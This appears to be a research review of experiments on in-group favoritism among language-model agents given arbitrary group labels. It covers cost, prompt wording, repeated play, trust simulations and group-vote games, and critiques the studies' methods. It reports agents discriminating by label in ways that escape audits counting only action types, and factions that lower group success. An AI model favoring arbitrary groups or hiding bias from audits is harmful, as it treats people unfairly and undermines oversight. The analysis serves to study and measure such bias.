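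Even before the reversal, the trend had exceptions, such as gpt-4.1-mini, which showed more favoritism than the full gpt-4.1. The three Claude models show the opposite trend, with a label effect only in Haiku. But Haiku 4.5 also belongs to an earlier generation than the other two, so the difference may have nothing to do with size. Developers change their training methods between generations, and a model that has learned to split things evenly would show no label effect however capable it was. Chen did not test the most capable Claude model.

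### When the score cannot go any higher

The costless task also can't show much further increase in favoritism on the models with the strongest label effects, because the label alone brings them close to the maximum score. On gpt-5.6-terra, the label added 9.57 points of favoritism, and a record of ten earlier rounds added another 0.43. The highest possible score is 10, so the record could not have added more than that.

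The two effects also add up to 10, within rounding, on gpt-5.1, gpt-5.2, gpt-5.4, gpt-5.6-luna and o4-mini. For all six models, the costless task cannot measure the effect of history or of any other influence that might strengthen favoritism, such as competition between the groups.

Chen attributes the small history effects in the costless task to this ceiling, but the ceiling can't explain all of them. Adding the history to the label raised favoritism by only 0.42 points on gpt-4.1-mini, to 6.65, and by 1.22 points on gpt-4.1, to 6.08. Both models still had more than three points of room left. Some of their agents may have already given everything to the in-group, but the others could still have favored it more.

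### Fewer points to divide

The costly task lowers the highest possible favoritism score, which complicates Chen's main comparison. An agent that keeps *k* of its ten points has only 10 − *k* to give away, so its score cannot exceed 10 − *k*. Without a history, Chen's agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points on average, depending on the model. The highest possible average score was therefore 6.6 for the most generous model and 1.3 for the least generous.

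The favoritism score, which is the in-group recipient's points minus the out-group recipient's, can fall just because the agent keeps some points for itself. Suppose an agent gives 8 points to the in-group recipient and 2 to the out-group recipient, for a score of 6. If it then keeps 5 points and divides the other 5 in the same proportion, it gives 4 and 1, and its score drops to 3, even though the in-group recipient still gets four times as much as the out-group recipient.

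The score of gpt-5.6-terra in the costly task, 2.25, could reflect very different behavior. An agent would get this score if it kept 7.75 points and gave the rest to its own group, leaving nothing for the out-group. It would also get this score if it kept four points, gave about 4.1 to its own group, and gave the out-group about 1.9, almost a third of what it handed out.

One of Chen's follow-up tests suggests that the proportions can change much less than the scores. Agents that could keep points kept about four, and their label effect was about 2.6. If their score was zero with the labels hidden, they gave about 4.3 points to the in-group and 1.7 to the out-group, so the in-group got 72% of the points given away. By the same calculation, gpt-4.1-mini's label effect of 6.23 when giving cost it nothing corresponds to an in-group share of 81%. Chen describes the division in the follow-up test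 as almost even, which does not fit the numbers.

The right measure depends on the experiment's purpose. In a simulated economy, the gap in points determines how far apart the two groups end up, and letting agents keep points clearly narrows it. The in-group's share of the points given away is more informative about whether a model still prefers its own group. Chen's finding that costs reduce favoritism is well supported for the gap, but much less so for the preference.

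### Earlier experiments with a cost

Chen also claims that every published minimal-group study of language models, including Leng and Yuan's, used a costless task. That fairly describes the matrices used by Wang and colleagues, but most of Leng and Yuan's games put the model's own payoff at stake.

In one of the early dictator games, GPT-4 always gave up 100 points for an in-group partner and never for an out-group partner. In the 2024 version of the paper, GPT-4 could give up 200 points so that its partner would gain 400. It did so in 133 of 200 replies with an in-group partner, compared with 81 of 200 when the prompt mentioned no groups. The difference is 26 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 35 for that one prompt.

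Leng and Yuan had found favoritism at a cost before Chen's experiment. Their results are compatible with Chen's, because most of Chen's models also kept some label effect in the costly task. But Leng and Yuan's games can make the effect look larger because they give the model only two options. If the model is close to indifferent between them, a slight preference for its own group may be enough to switch nearly every reply from one option to the other. When the model has ten points to divide, a slight preference can show up as a small difference.

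### How people respond to a cost

People also favor their group less when they could keep the money themselves. In *"Do the Right Thing" for Whom?*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2020) measured favoritism with and without that option in the same 502 US residents, who played for small amounts of real money. Each participant divided 100 points three times: with a member of their own group, with a member of the other group, and between one member of each group while keeping nothing.

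When participants divided points they could not keep, they gave the in-group recipient about 25 more than the out-group recipient. (The paper reports half that figure because it measures the distance from an even split.) When participants could keep the points, they gave an in-group member only about 7 more than an out-group member. Favoritism was therefore 3.6 times as large when they could not keep the points. For gpt-4.1-mini, the ratio is 3.4.

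Chen calls the label effect in the costless task largely an artifact of that task. The human results make this harder to accept, because nobody would conclude from them that people's favoritism isn't real. A preference normally has less influence when acting on it means giving something up. But gpt-4.1-mini does differ from these participants in the strength of its favoritism, which is about two and a half times theirs in both tasks when the scores are put on the same scale.

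The parallel is imperfect because Bilancini and colleagues grouped people who had given the same answers to at least three of five questions, so members had something in common. Also, when their participants could keep points, they made a separate decision about each recipient, while Chen's agents saw both recipients at once and could compare them directly.

### Costs that nobody pays

For a language model, the cost is only a number in the prompt. Chen points to research on hypothetical and real stakes as the human counterpart, but the meta-analysis Chen cites, *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019), compares only smaller and larger sums of real money. Across 31 comparisons with 3,233 participants, larger sums reduced offers slightly in the dictator game (*d* = 0.145) and hardly at all in the ultimatum game (*d* = 0.017).

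Larney and colleagues left out experiments with hypothetical money, partly because it is unclear whether people treat different imaginary sums differently. They say earlier comparisons of hypothetical and real stakes had varied results. Their meta-analysis also doesn't cover group favoritism, so we can't use it to learn whether people would favor their group more with imaginary money than with real money. We would need to know that to judge an experiment in which all the money is imaginary.

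Some evidence suggests that the size of an imaginary stake has little effect on models' choices. Leng and Yuan told GPT-4, LLaMA 3-70B and Mixtral 8x7B that 100 points were worth $0.01, $1, $100 or $10,000, so giving up 200 points would cost the model anywhere from two cents to $20,000. The models' choices hardly changed. These games did not involve groups, but Chen found something similar with groups on gpt-4.1-mini, where favoritism per ten points stayed about the same whether the agent had 4 coins to divide or 100.

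By contrast, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, report that the size of the payoffs does affect whether agents cooperate. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, found that language models' giving in dictator games varied with the model and the phrasing of the prompt, without a clear pattern. This variation matters for Chen's costly task because the points an agent keeps set the upper limit on its favoritism score.

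If the models do not treat points as something to lose, the SELF option may reduce favoritism for other reasons. It gives the agent a third place to put points, so a model that tends to spread points around would have fewer left for its own group. It may also make the task look more like a dictator game, where fairness is a familiar theme.

A third version of the task could separate these explanations by replacing SELF with a discard pile that benefits nobody. If the label effect fell as far as it does with SELF, the agent's own interest would not be needed to explain the drop. If the effect stayed near its level in the task where the agent has nothing to give up, the chance to keep points would be the more likely cause. The first outcome is a serious possibility, because Chen made lopsided allocations much rarer by deleting the sentence telling the agent that it would receive nothing, without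 giving the agent anything to lose.

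## How much depends on the wording of the prompt?

Rewording the prompt without changing the rules can move the label effect by several points out of ten in the costless task. In the costly task, it can eliminate the history effect in some models. Much of the evidence comes from one preprint by Chen, who tested the effect of wording most directly, first by changing single phrases and then by rewriting the whole prompt.

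### One sentence in the costless prompt

In the first test, Chen changed the costless prompt one phrase at a time and reran the conditions without a history, with 72 calls for each version. Under the original prompt, 54% to 58% of replies gave all ten points to one recipient and none to the other. That share fell to 25% when Chen deleted the sentence "you receive nothing either way", and to zero when Chen added an option to keep points.

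The fall to zero is partly automatic, because an agent that keeps some points no longer has ten to give. The fall to 25% is more informative, because the agent still has ten points to give and two recipients. With 72 calls per version, the drop of about 30 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 15, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Chen concludes that a costless split between two others encourages the model to act out its group membership, and that this behavior largely subsides once the decision has a cost. But the deleted sentence did not affect any costs. It may have hinted that the model should use the labels, since ruling out self-interest leaves them as the most obvious basis for a decision. It may also have made the task look more like a psychology experiment. Either way, part of the favoritism in the costless task is a response to how the prompt describes the situation.

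The test does not show how large that part is. Chen doesn't name the model or give the label effect for the shortened prompt. The average favoritism score would have dropped by about 3 points if the replies that stopped splitting 10 and 0 had all switched to 5 and 5, but by only about 1 point if they had all switched to 8 and 2.

### Four versions of the same prompt

For the second test, Chen ran the fifteen OpenAI models on four versions of each task, with eight societies per model and version. The versions were the original prompt, a plain-prose rewrite, a compressed list of keys and values, and a prompt with "group" replaced by "team".

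In the costless task, changing the prompt's wording changed the label effect by 3 to 5 points, at least half the median effect of about 6 points among models with a strong one. With the "team" wording, gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.6-terra reached the maximum of 10 points, but both were already close to it with the original wording, so they can't be used to measure how much stronger "team" is than "group".

The word "team" also changes the meaning of the prompt, because teammates normally share a goal and often compete against another team. A model that gives teammates more may therefore be responding sensibly to a different situation. Reminders of competition or loyalty strengthen favoritism in people too. Changing the prompt's layout is a cleaner test because it should not change the meaning.

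Layout mattered a great deal for some models. In the costly task, ten rounds of history raised favoritism on gpt-4.1-mini by 3.77 points under the original wording but lowered it by 0.10 in plain prose. On gpt-4o, the effect fell from 2.45 points to 0.58. These models may have had trouble extracting the pattern from prose, in which case the change affected their reading of the history rather than their willingness to favor anyone. An experimenter could check by asking the agent, in a separate call, which group had been more generous to it. If the agent answered correctly but still divided its points evenly, poor reading would not explain the result.

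Chen reports three results that held under all four wordings:

- The label effect stayed small in the costly task. The range between a model's highest and lowest value had a median of 1.2 points.
- The history effect in the costly task stayed above 2 points on nine of the stronger models.
- On gpt-6-astra and gpt-4.1-nano, neither wording nor history produced much favoritism.

The median label effect in the costly task was only about 1.9 points under the original wording, so a median range of 1.2 points across the four versions is proportionally large. Still, on a model with both median values, the effect would be at least 0.7 points under all four versions. A small label effect therefore probably remains on a typical model when the prompt is reworded. On o3, where the effect was 1.27 points under the original wording, the same range could nearly eliminate it.

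The second result is the stronger one. Twelve of the fifteen models had a history effect above 2 points under the original wording, and nine of those stayed above 2 points under every version. Chen therefore makes the strong claim about history only for those nine, and gives the effect sizes a wording range of about ±2 points. That range is too narrow for gpt-4.1-mini, which had an effect of 3.77 points but gave −0.10 under the prose version.

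Extra information can matter as much as wording. In another experiment, Chen divided twelve agents into three groups and printed each agent's wealth beside its name. On gpt-4.1-mini, favoritism was 4.0 points with the wealth figures and 6.7 without them. Chen reports that printing the figures reduced favoritism even when everyone had the same amount. Equal figures give an agent no reason to prefer one recipient, but they may make the task look more like a problem of fair distribution.

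### Incomes, personas and step-by-step reasoning

In games with and without groups, Leng and Yuan varied the household income that the prompt assigned to GPT-4, LLaMA 3-70B and Mixtral 8x7B ($17,000, $74,202 or $216,056 a year) and the dollar value of the points. Whatever the income or exchange rate, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3-70B gave more weight to the players' combined payoff when the partner belonged to their own group.

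Leng and Yuan also gave the models personas based on participants in Yan Chen and Li's 2009 experiment. Age, gender and donation history made little difference, but a stated strategy had a large effect. For example, models told that their strategy was to choose equal payoffs became more averse to inequality, which is close to following an instruction. When Leng and Yuan averaged over the whole mixture of personas, the results resembled those without personas, although the strength of each motive shifted somewhat.

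Removing the request to reason step by step had a less predictable effect. It made GPT-4 favor in-group partners more and LLaMA 3-70B favor them less, so no single correction for the format would work for both models. It is also unclear whether step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 more generous overall, because Leng and Yuan write in their main text that it did, and in their appendix that it made GPT-4 more self-interested.

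None of these variations changed the sentence that tells the model whether its partner is from its own group. The group effect persisted when the setting around that sentence changed, but these variations don't show whether it would persist if the sentence were paraphrased.

### Dictator games without groups

Wording can affect an agent's choices even when no groups are involved. In Ma's dictator games, the agent divides money with one recipient, and the prompt mentions no teams or categories. Ma ran 10,000 trials on each of ten models, including GPT-4o and three versions of Llama 3.1. Each trial randomly combined a persona, an amount of money and a description of the recipient as a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the agent would meet after the game.

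| Change in the prompt | What people usually do | Models that did the same |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient is a friend, not a stranger | Give more | 6 of 10 |
| Agent will meet the stranger afterward | Give more | 8 of 10 |
| Agent may also take the recipient's money | Give less | 7 of 10 |
| More money to divide | Give a smaller share | 5 of 10 |

In the discussion, Ma calls the models' responses to framing inconsistent. That description fits the results of changing the amount of money better than those of the other three changes, for which most models shifted in the same direction as people. The smallest Phi and Qwen models, two of the ten tested, also had little chance to show a pattern. Ma discarded trials with faulty arithmetic, which left fewer than 800 of the 10,000 for these models.

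Personas were less reliable. People tend to give more as they get older, but none of the models reproduced this when the prompt gave the agent an age. Six models followed the human pattern for education, and four followed it for gender. GPT-4o matched people on only two of the fourteen factors Ma examined, although human research is unsettled on two of the fourteen.

A few words about the recipient's relation to the agent are thus enough to change how much most of these models give. A label such as "your own group" also describes a relation, so the label effect could be one case of a general responsiveness to social ties mentioned in the prompt. Unlike friendship, membership in an arbitrary group is not a real reason for generosity. A model that treats the two alike still favors its group, but not necessarily because of any special attachment to groups.

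Ma's results also suggest why small changes in wording can have large effects. Most of the models concentrated their answers on two choices, giving nothing or half. People often make those choices too, but their other answers are more spread out. A slight change in the prompt can therefore switch many of a model's replies from one choice to the other, just as a slight preference could in Leng and Yuan's two-option games.

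### When a 2-point effect moves by 2 points

Repeating a prompt reduces the sampling error that comes from variation between replies, but not the formulation error that comes from choosing one of many wordings that describe the same task.

Suppose an experimenter uses a single prompt, makes 1,000 calls with the labels shown and 1,000 with them hidden, and measures a label effect of 2 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the difference is 3 × √(2/1000), or about 0.13. This gives a narrow 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.7 to 2.3.

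The experimenter then tries three paraphrases and gets effects of 4, 2 and 0 points. The average effect over all four wordings is still 2, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. If we treat the four as a random sample of possible wordings, the 95% interval for the average runs from −0.6 to 4.6. The evidence for an effect under the original prompt is unchanged, but the data don't establish that the model favors its group in general, because they are compatible with an average effect of zero across wordings.

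In general, for *k* wordings with *n* calls per condition for each, the variance of the average effect is

τ²/*k* + 2σ²/(*kn*),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between wordings and σ is the standard deviation between replies to the same prompt. More calls shrink only the second term. With one wording, the first term remains τ² however many calls the experimenter makes, and there is no way to estimate it.

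It matters whether "moves by 2" means up to 2 points in either direction or a total range of 2. If the four wordings gave 1, 2, 2 and 3 points, a total range of 2, the average would again be 2, but the interval would run from about 0.7 to 3.3 and exclude zero, and the effect would be positive in every version tested. Authors should therefore report the result for each wording as well as the average. These intervals are only a guide, since experimenters choose their paraphrases by hand and may choose ones that are too similar.

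Changing the random seed or temperature can't replace this test, because those checks mainly concern variation between replies to the same prompt. Chen reran three models with new random seeds and five at lower temperatures, which make a model's replies less varied. The signs of the effects did not change. Leng and Yuan likewise found no significant change in the group effect on GPT-4 or LLaMA 3-70B when they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8. On gpt-4.1-mini, the history effect passed Chen's temperature check but disappeared when the prompt was in plain prose.

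### What a sound test would vary

A better test would spread its calls over many prompts that all describe the same allocation. At least five features should vary.

| Feature | Possible versions | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Label names | Colors, shapes, invented words | A preference for a particular word |
| Order of recipients | In-group first, out-group first | A preference for a position |
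| Word for the group | "Group", "team", "set", or no noun at all | Associations such as rivalry between teams |
| Format | Prose, list, keys and values | Difficulty reading one layout |
| Language | English and several others | Habits learned from English text |

There are independent reasons to vary the first two. Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*, examine language models for biases toward the first option, the last option and common words. Chen reshuffles the group names, which controls for preferences for particular words, at least on average.

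The order in which a prompt lists recipients can bias the results even when it is the same in every condition. For example, a model might split evenly between recipients it can't tell apart, but give more to the first one whenever the prompt distinguishes them. If the in-group recipient always comes first, this model will show a label effect without any preference for its group. Comparing shown labels with hidden ones does not remove the error, because the model favors the first recipient only when labels are shown. Swapping the order in half the trials removes it, because the model then favors the out-group as often as the in-group.

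The language of the prompt has received the least attention. The prompts that Chen quotes and that Leng and Yuan print are in English. Han and colleagues compared cooperation between agents across languages, but that isn't a test of arbitrary groups. Translating a prompt can change its tone as well as its language, because the nearest equivalent of "group" or "team" may be warmer or more formal than the English word. Using several translations into each language would help separate the effect of the language from the effect of word choice.

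Such a test needs relatively few calls. Five pairs of labels, two orders, four words for the group, three formats and three languages make 360 prompts. Running each prompt ten times with the labels shown and ten times with them hidden takes 7,200 calls per model. By comparison, Chen's 3.3 million calls average more than 180,000 per model.

Researchers already study other biases at this scale. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tests 45 models for eight cognitive biases, using 220 decision scenarios and controlled variations of the prompts. It covers more than 2.8 million responses, or about 280 per model and scenario. A minimal-group experiment with the same design could estimate how often a model favors its own group across reasonable descriptions of the task, and identify the descriptions under which the favoritism disappears or reverses.

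## What happens to trust and cooperation over repeated play?

Over repeated play, agents that can see group labels increasingly treat the two groups differently. Most models also favor their own group more strongly once the prompt contains a record of each group favoring itself. This evidence comes mainly from two single-author preprints, one by Lee (May 2026) and one by Chen. There is less evidence on cooperation, and the most relevant study tests whether a group of agents can reach a joint decision.

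### Lee's 500-turn simulation

Lee put 20 agents in each simulation and labeled ten of them Kappa and ten Tilon. On each turn, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and picked one of six actions: compliment, cooperate, stay neutral, gossip, criticize or offer an alliance. There were no points to divide. Lee tested six model families, all small (7 to 12 billion parameters), under three conditions:

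- Hidden labels: the prompt never showed the partner's group.
- Visible labels: the prompt showed both agents' groups.
- Scarcity: labels were visible, and each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns.

With 20 random seeds for each model and condition, this made 360 simulations.

The program calculates "trust" from the agents' interactions, without any self-report from the model. Each agent has a trust score from 0 to 1 for each of its 19 peers, starting at 0.5. A compliment raises both agents' scores for each other by 0.15, cooperation raises them by 0.20, criticism lowers them by 0.15, and a neutral reply leaves them unchanged. The prompt lists the agent's current scores, so earlier treatment can influence later choices.

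Lee uses three measures:

- In-group trust bias is an agent's average score for in-group peers minus its average score for out-group peers.
- Action homophily is the average change in trust per interaction with an in-group partner, minus the same average for out-group partners. Homophily normally means seeking out similar partners, but these agents could not choose their partners, so the measure only captures how they treated them.
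- Network assortativity measures clustering. Lee links two agents if their mutual trust averages at least 0.6, then tests whether the links tend to join agents with the same label. A value of 1 would mean that every link does.

| Model family | Trust bias, hidden labels | Trust bias, visible labels | Trust bias, scarcity | Action homophily, visible labels | Assortativity, visible labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
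| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.054 | 0.093 |
| Falcon | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Mistral | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 0.022 | −0.012 |
| LLaMA | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 0.019 | −0.021 |
| Gemma | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.018 | −0.006 |
| OLMo | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 | 0.011 | −0.042 |

All six model families favored their own group when labels were visible, and none did when labels were hidden. The gaps are modest, with the largest, Qwen3's, half of what a single act of cooperation adds to a trust score. Lee also reports Cohen's *d* values between 0.84 and 4.52, but these are the gaps divided by the variation between runs of the same model, and Lee warns against comparing them with the usual benchmarks for people.

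Lee counts only positive assortativity as clustering, so only Qwen3 and Falcon qualify. But with 20 agents, random links give an assortativity of about −1/19, or −0.05, rather than zero, because only 9 of an agent's 19 possible partners share its label. The hidden-label simulations came out close to that value. Compared with those simulations, assortativity was higher by about 0.15 in Qwen3 and Falcon, by 0.03 to 0.04 in LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma, and by 0.01 in OLMo.

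### How much repetition there was

Lee's 20 agents formed 190 pairs, so over 500 turns any two agents met only 2.6 times on average, and most had little history with each other.

The trust bias is also nearly a restatement of action homophily, so the two columns in the table are not independent evidence. If each meeting adds 0.054 more trust within Qwen3's groups than between them, 2.6 meetings should produce a gap of about 0.14. The measured gap was smaller, at 0.100, probably in part because scores cannot rise above 1.

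Lee describes a feedback loop in which favoritism raises trust and higher trust leads to more favoritism. The trust gap kept widening until the last turn, but it would have done so even if the level of favoritism had stayed constant. Stronger favoritism in the late turns than in the early ones would be evidence for a loop.

Lee expected scarcity to leave the trust bias unchanged or strengthen it, since an established theory in social psychology holds that competition for resources makes groups more hostile to each other. But the bias was lower under scarcity in all six families. Lee tested only for increases, and so reports only that the bias did not increase significantly.

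Some of the drop may occur simply because the limit leaves fewer chances to do the most valuable favors for the in-group. This can't explain the drop in LLaMA, which hardly ever cooperated or offered alliances under scarcity and had no limit on compliments. It had complimented in-group partners 11.9 percentage points more often than out-group partners, and under scarcity that gap shrank to 5.3 points. The limit also didn't make the groups compete, because what one agent used took nothing from the others, so Lee's scarcity condition is a weak test of the theory.

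### Why counting actions missed the bias

Suppose an agent meets 50 in-group and 50 out-group partners and gives 80 compliments in total. It might compliment 40 partners from each group, or 46 from its own and 34 from the other. A count of its actions would be the same in both cases.

LLaMA's behavior was close to this example. Making the labels visible changed the share of each action type by at most 0.6 percentage points, even though compliments went disproportionately to the in-group. Qwen3's mix of actions changed more, shifting about 10 points from compliments to cooperation, but that alone does not show who benefited. Its neutral replies were 30 points more common toward out-group partners. Criticism and gossip did not increase in any model family, so an auditor looking for hostile acts would have found nothing.

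Lee quotes two consecutive turns by a Qwen3 agent that belonged to the Kappa group and had been assigned a "diplomatic and fair" personality. The agent greeted a Tilon partner neutrally and then complimented a Kappa partner, although its trust score for both was 0.50.

Lee concludes that standard audits cannot detect this discrimination, which is true of audits that only count types of action. Anyone who sorted the same log by the recipient's group would see the difference at once, and comparing groups is an obvious step when checking for discrimination. Logs therefore need to record each action's recipient and the recipient's group.

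### How Lee's prompts presented the groups

The group labels in Lee's main experiment were prominent, appearing up to 21 times in a prompt because the list of trust scores included every peer's group. When Lee cut this to two mentions, one for the agent's own group and one for its partner's, agents from all six model families still favored their own group, but the effect shrank to between 34% (LLaMA) and 80% (Mistral) of its earlier size.

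In another version, the prompt told agents that group cohesion could bring advantages and that competition between the groups mattered. Lee expected this to strengthen the bias if agents were simply following cues in the prompt. Instead, Qwen3's trust bias fell to 0.049, and the biases of LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma fell nearly to zero. Lee takes this as evidence against prompt compliance, but the evidence is weak because LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma now complimented their partners in 98% to 99% of turns, which left little room to show a preference.

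Lee also reran the hidden-label and visible-label conditions and recorded the one-sentence reason agents gave for each action. With visible labels, between 6.9% (Gemma) and 30.5% (LLaMA) of the reasons named a group. One Qwen3 agent justified a neutral reply by calling the two agents members of "rival groups", although nothing in the prompt described the groups as rivals.

### What ten rounds of sharing add

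Chen's experiment tests more directly whether past favoritism leads to more favoritism, because it compares agents' decisions with and without the log of their ten rounds of play. In the costly task, the log increased favoritism in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, and in 11 of them the increase was about 3.5 to 8 points out of 10.

Chen also varied the number of rounds from 0 to 20. The table shows the history effect after ten rounds for the twelve models whose growth pattern Chen describes.

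| Model | History effect, costly task | As the number of rounds increased |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 8.04 | Leveled off after 2 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 7.75 | Leveled off after 2 |
| o4-mini | 5.68 | Leveled off after 5 |
| gpt-5.4 | 5.57 | Leveled off after 5 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 5.10 | Leveled off after 5 |
| o3 | 7.21 | Still rising at 10 to 20 |
| gpt-5.2 | 5.20 | Still rising at 10 to 20 |
| gpt-4.1 | 4.76 | Still rising at 10 to 20 |
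| gpt-5.1 | 4.09 | Still rising at 10 to 20 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.73 | Flat |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.07 | Flat |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.01 | Flat |

On gpt-5.6-luna, gpt-5.6-terra and gpt-5.4, the label and history effects add up to almost exactly 10. With a history, agents running on these models gave the in-group recipient almost everything and kept nothing. Luna and terra came close to this after only two rounds.

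The log also made agents more generous. On every model except gpt-6-astra and gpt-4.1-nano, they kept at most 2.8 points with the log and at least 3.4 without it. This generosity may account for part of the history effect, because an agent that gives away more points in the same proportions gets a higher favoritism score even if its preference for its own group is no stronger.

The labels partly shape the history. In the first round, agents have nothing else to distinguish their peers by, and any favoritism they show goes into the log they see in later rounds. Models that ignored the label from the start, such as gpt-6-astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, had logs of even splits and kept splitting evenly. Claude Haiku 4.5, which responded to the label, had a history effect of 4.45 points.

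On gpt-4.1-mini, the history effect was also weaker in larger societies, falling from 5.95 points with two agents in each group to 3.49 with nine. Chen suggests that the groups are harder to work out from names when there are more agents. In societies with a group of three and a group of nine, members of the smaller group showed a stronger effect (5.8 points against 4.3).

### Strangers with familiar labels

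To test whether an agent favors its in-group peers simply because they had been generous to it, Chen added two newcomers, one with each label, and noted in the log that neither had interacted with anyone yet. On 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, the history still increased favoritism toward the newcomer with the agent's own label, so repaying individuals can't explain this increase. On gpt-4.1-mini, it was 3.49 points (95% confidence interval 2.43 to 4.56), almost as large as the 3.77 points for familiar peers.

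Chen also found favoritism when the final decision hid the labels but kept the familiar names. To check whether this was a group bias that no longer needed a label, Chen ran an "alias test", in which the agent chose between the same two peers under new random names while the log kept their old ones. With labels hidden, favoritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 points to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

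This outcome was close to guaranteed. Without a label or a familiar name, nothing in the prompt indicates which recipient belongs to the in-group, so even a strongly biased agent would show no favoritism on average. The test does show that the earlier favoritism depended on recognizing the names. But because a log entry about A7 records both how A7 behaved and which group A7 belongs to, the agent could have been rewarding A7's behavior or favoring A7's group.

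The other half of the alias test is more informative because the design did not determine its outcome. When the labels stayed visible, renaming the peers changed favoritism by no more than 0.4 points for 11 of the 15 models and by at most 1.4 for the rest. Knowing the individual made little difference once the agent could see the recipient's group. But these peers had mostly behaved like the rest of their group, so recognizing one gave the agent little information beyond the label.

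### Where Chen and Lee disagree

Chen presents the alias test as a correction to earlier work. According to Chen, that work interpreted favoritism that survives hidden labels as a group bias that "standard audits miss". Chen cites Lee for this view, but Lee's May 2026 preprint does not support it. Lee found no bias when labels were hidden and concluded that agents must see the labels for bias to appear. The audits that missed the bias counted action types in simulations with visible labels.

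*LLMs Trust Their Own* lists Lee's preprint under a different title, *Language model agents show in-group trust bias invisible to standard behavioural audits*, so Lee may have revised it. A revision could contain the claim Chen criticizes, although Chen cites the original title.

The two experiments also hide labels in different ways. Lee's agents never saw their partners' labels in the hidden condition, so they had no group history to remember. Chen's agents saw labels for ten rounds and lost them only for the final decision, when the log still recorded everyone's group. The results are compatible, because agents in both experiments favored their group only when they could tell who belonged to it.

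Chen's more justified criticism is that Lee's design does not separate the effect of the label from the effect of history, because agents who could see the labels always saw their current trust scores too.

### Groups that have to agree

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 9 to 25 agents running on three to five open-weight models. In each round, every agent casts a vote and sends it with a short message to two peers. In the Leader Election game, the group succeeds if at least 75% of the agents vote for the same leader within 20 rounds. In the Exclusion game, the agents vote to remove members one at a time until only a few remain. All agents succeed or fail together, and no agent gains by supporting a peer with the same label.

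In the prompt, agents saw either no labels, each agent's true model family (such as Qwen or Gemma), or false labels made by shuffling the family names. Del Giudice and colleagues linked two agents when one adopted the vote the other had sent it, looked for clusters in the resulting network, and compared the clusters with the labels. Their score is about 0 if the clusters and labels are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly. For runs without labels, they compared the clusters with the true families.

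| Labels in the prompt | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

Agents thus formed factions around whatever label they saw, whether or not it was true. Because family names have reputations, Del Giudice and colleagues repeated the experiment with colors such as teal and coral, and factions formed again. Shuffling the colors made the labels as arbitrary as those in a minimal-group experiment. In the twelve-agent Exclusion games with shuffled colors, the clusters matched the colors with scores of 0.72 and 0.75, and the true families with scores of about zero.

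Groups performed worse when factions formed. Those that saw true family names needed on average 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (units of text a model produces) to reach a decision, and their success rate was 81% instead of 96%. In a version of Leader Election where the elected leader's answer to a difficult science question became the group's answer, labeled groups were about 10% less likely to be correct. These figures compare true names with no names, so arbitrary labels could have a different effect.

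Besides favoritism, attempts to coordinate could also explain the factions. An agent that must agree with eight others on a leader, with no reason to prefer anyone, may use the label because nothing else distinguishes the candidates. Economists call such an option a focal point. In Exclusion, the game ends when the number of survivors is no larger than the size of the smallest family, so keeping one family and removing everyone else is an obvious plan. If each agent adopts that plan for its own family, the group splits even though all the agents are trying to coordinate. The science questions weaken this explanation, since agents could choose a leader by the quality of the answers, and factions still appeared.

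### The missing social dilemmas

Cooperation in these games means agreeing, and no agent has to give up anything for another. The standard tests of cooperation that requires a sacrifice are the trust game, the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Repeated versions of these three games between language-model agents in arbitrary groups appear to be very rare or nonexistent. Leng and Yuan's games put the model's own payoff at stake, but the model made only one decision in each.

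Related research does not show how arbitrary group labels affect trust and cooperation over repeated play. *The Memory Curse* (2026) studies how longer memories erode cooperation in repeated trust games, prisoner's dilemmas and public good games, but it does not study group membership. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) adapts Tajfel's procedure to test whose answers agents accept, but it groups agents by how similar their personas are rather than arbitrarily. Adding arbitrary group labels to the games in *The Memory Curse* would show whether agents forgive a defection more readily when the defector belongs to their own group.

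A mathematical model gives some idea of how a small bias could affect trust in a larger population. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* simulates 100 simple learning agents, which are not language models, each with an arbitrary label, A or B. The agents exchange opinions on yes-or-no issues, and each comes to trust those it agrees with. Some agents also have a bias of strength *b*. If *h* is how strongly a listener agrees with a message, a biased listener responds as if its agreement were *h* + *b* when the speaker shares its label and *h* − *b* when the speaker doesn't.

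With little bias, the population splits into two hostile camps that don't match the labels. With a stronger or more common bias, the camps match the labels in both opinion and trust. If the bias is stronger still, trust follows the labels regardless of the agents' opinions. The researchers put the bias in by hand, so the model shows what favoritism could lead to, not whether language models have it. They also compared the model's rule for updating trust with a language model's behavior, without group labels, and the rule predicted the direction of the change in trust in 86% of 712 measurements.

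### Unequal treatment without an in-group

An agent can also come to treat arbitrary groups unequally when it does not belong to any of them. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models assign tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ in any relevant way. The models developed biases about the groups and came to give them very different tasks. Their assignments were less fair than those of human participants, and newer and larger models were less fair than older and smaller ones.

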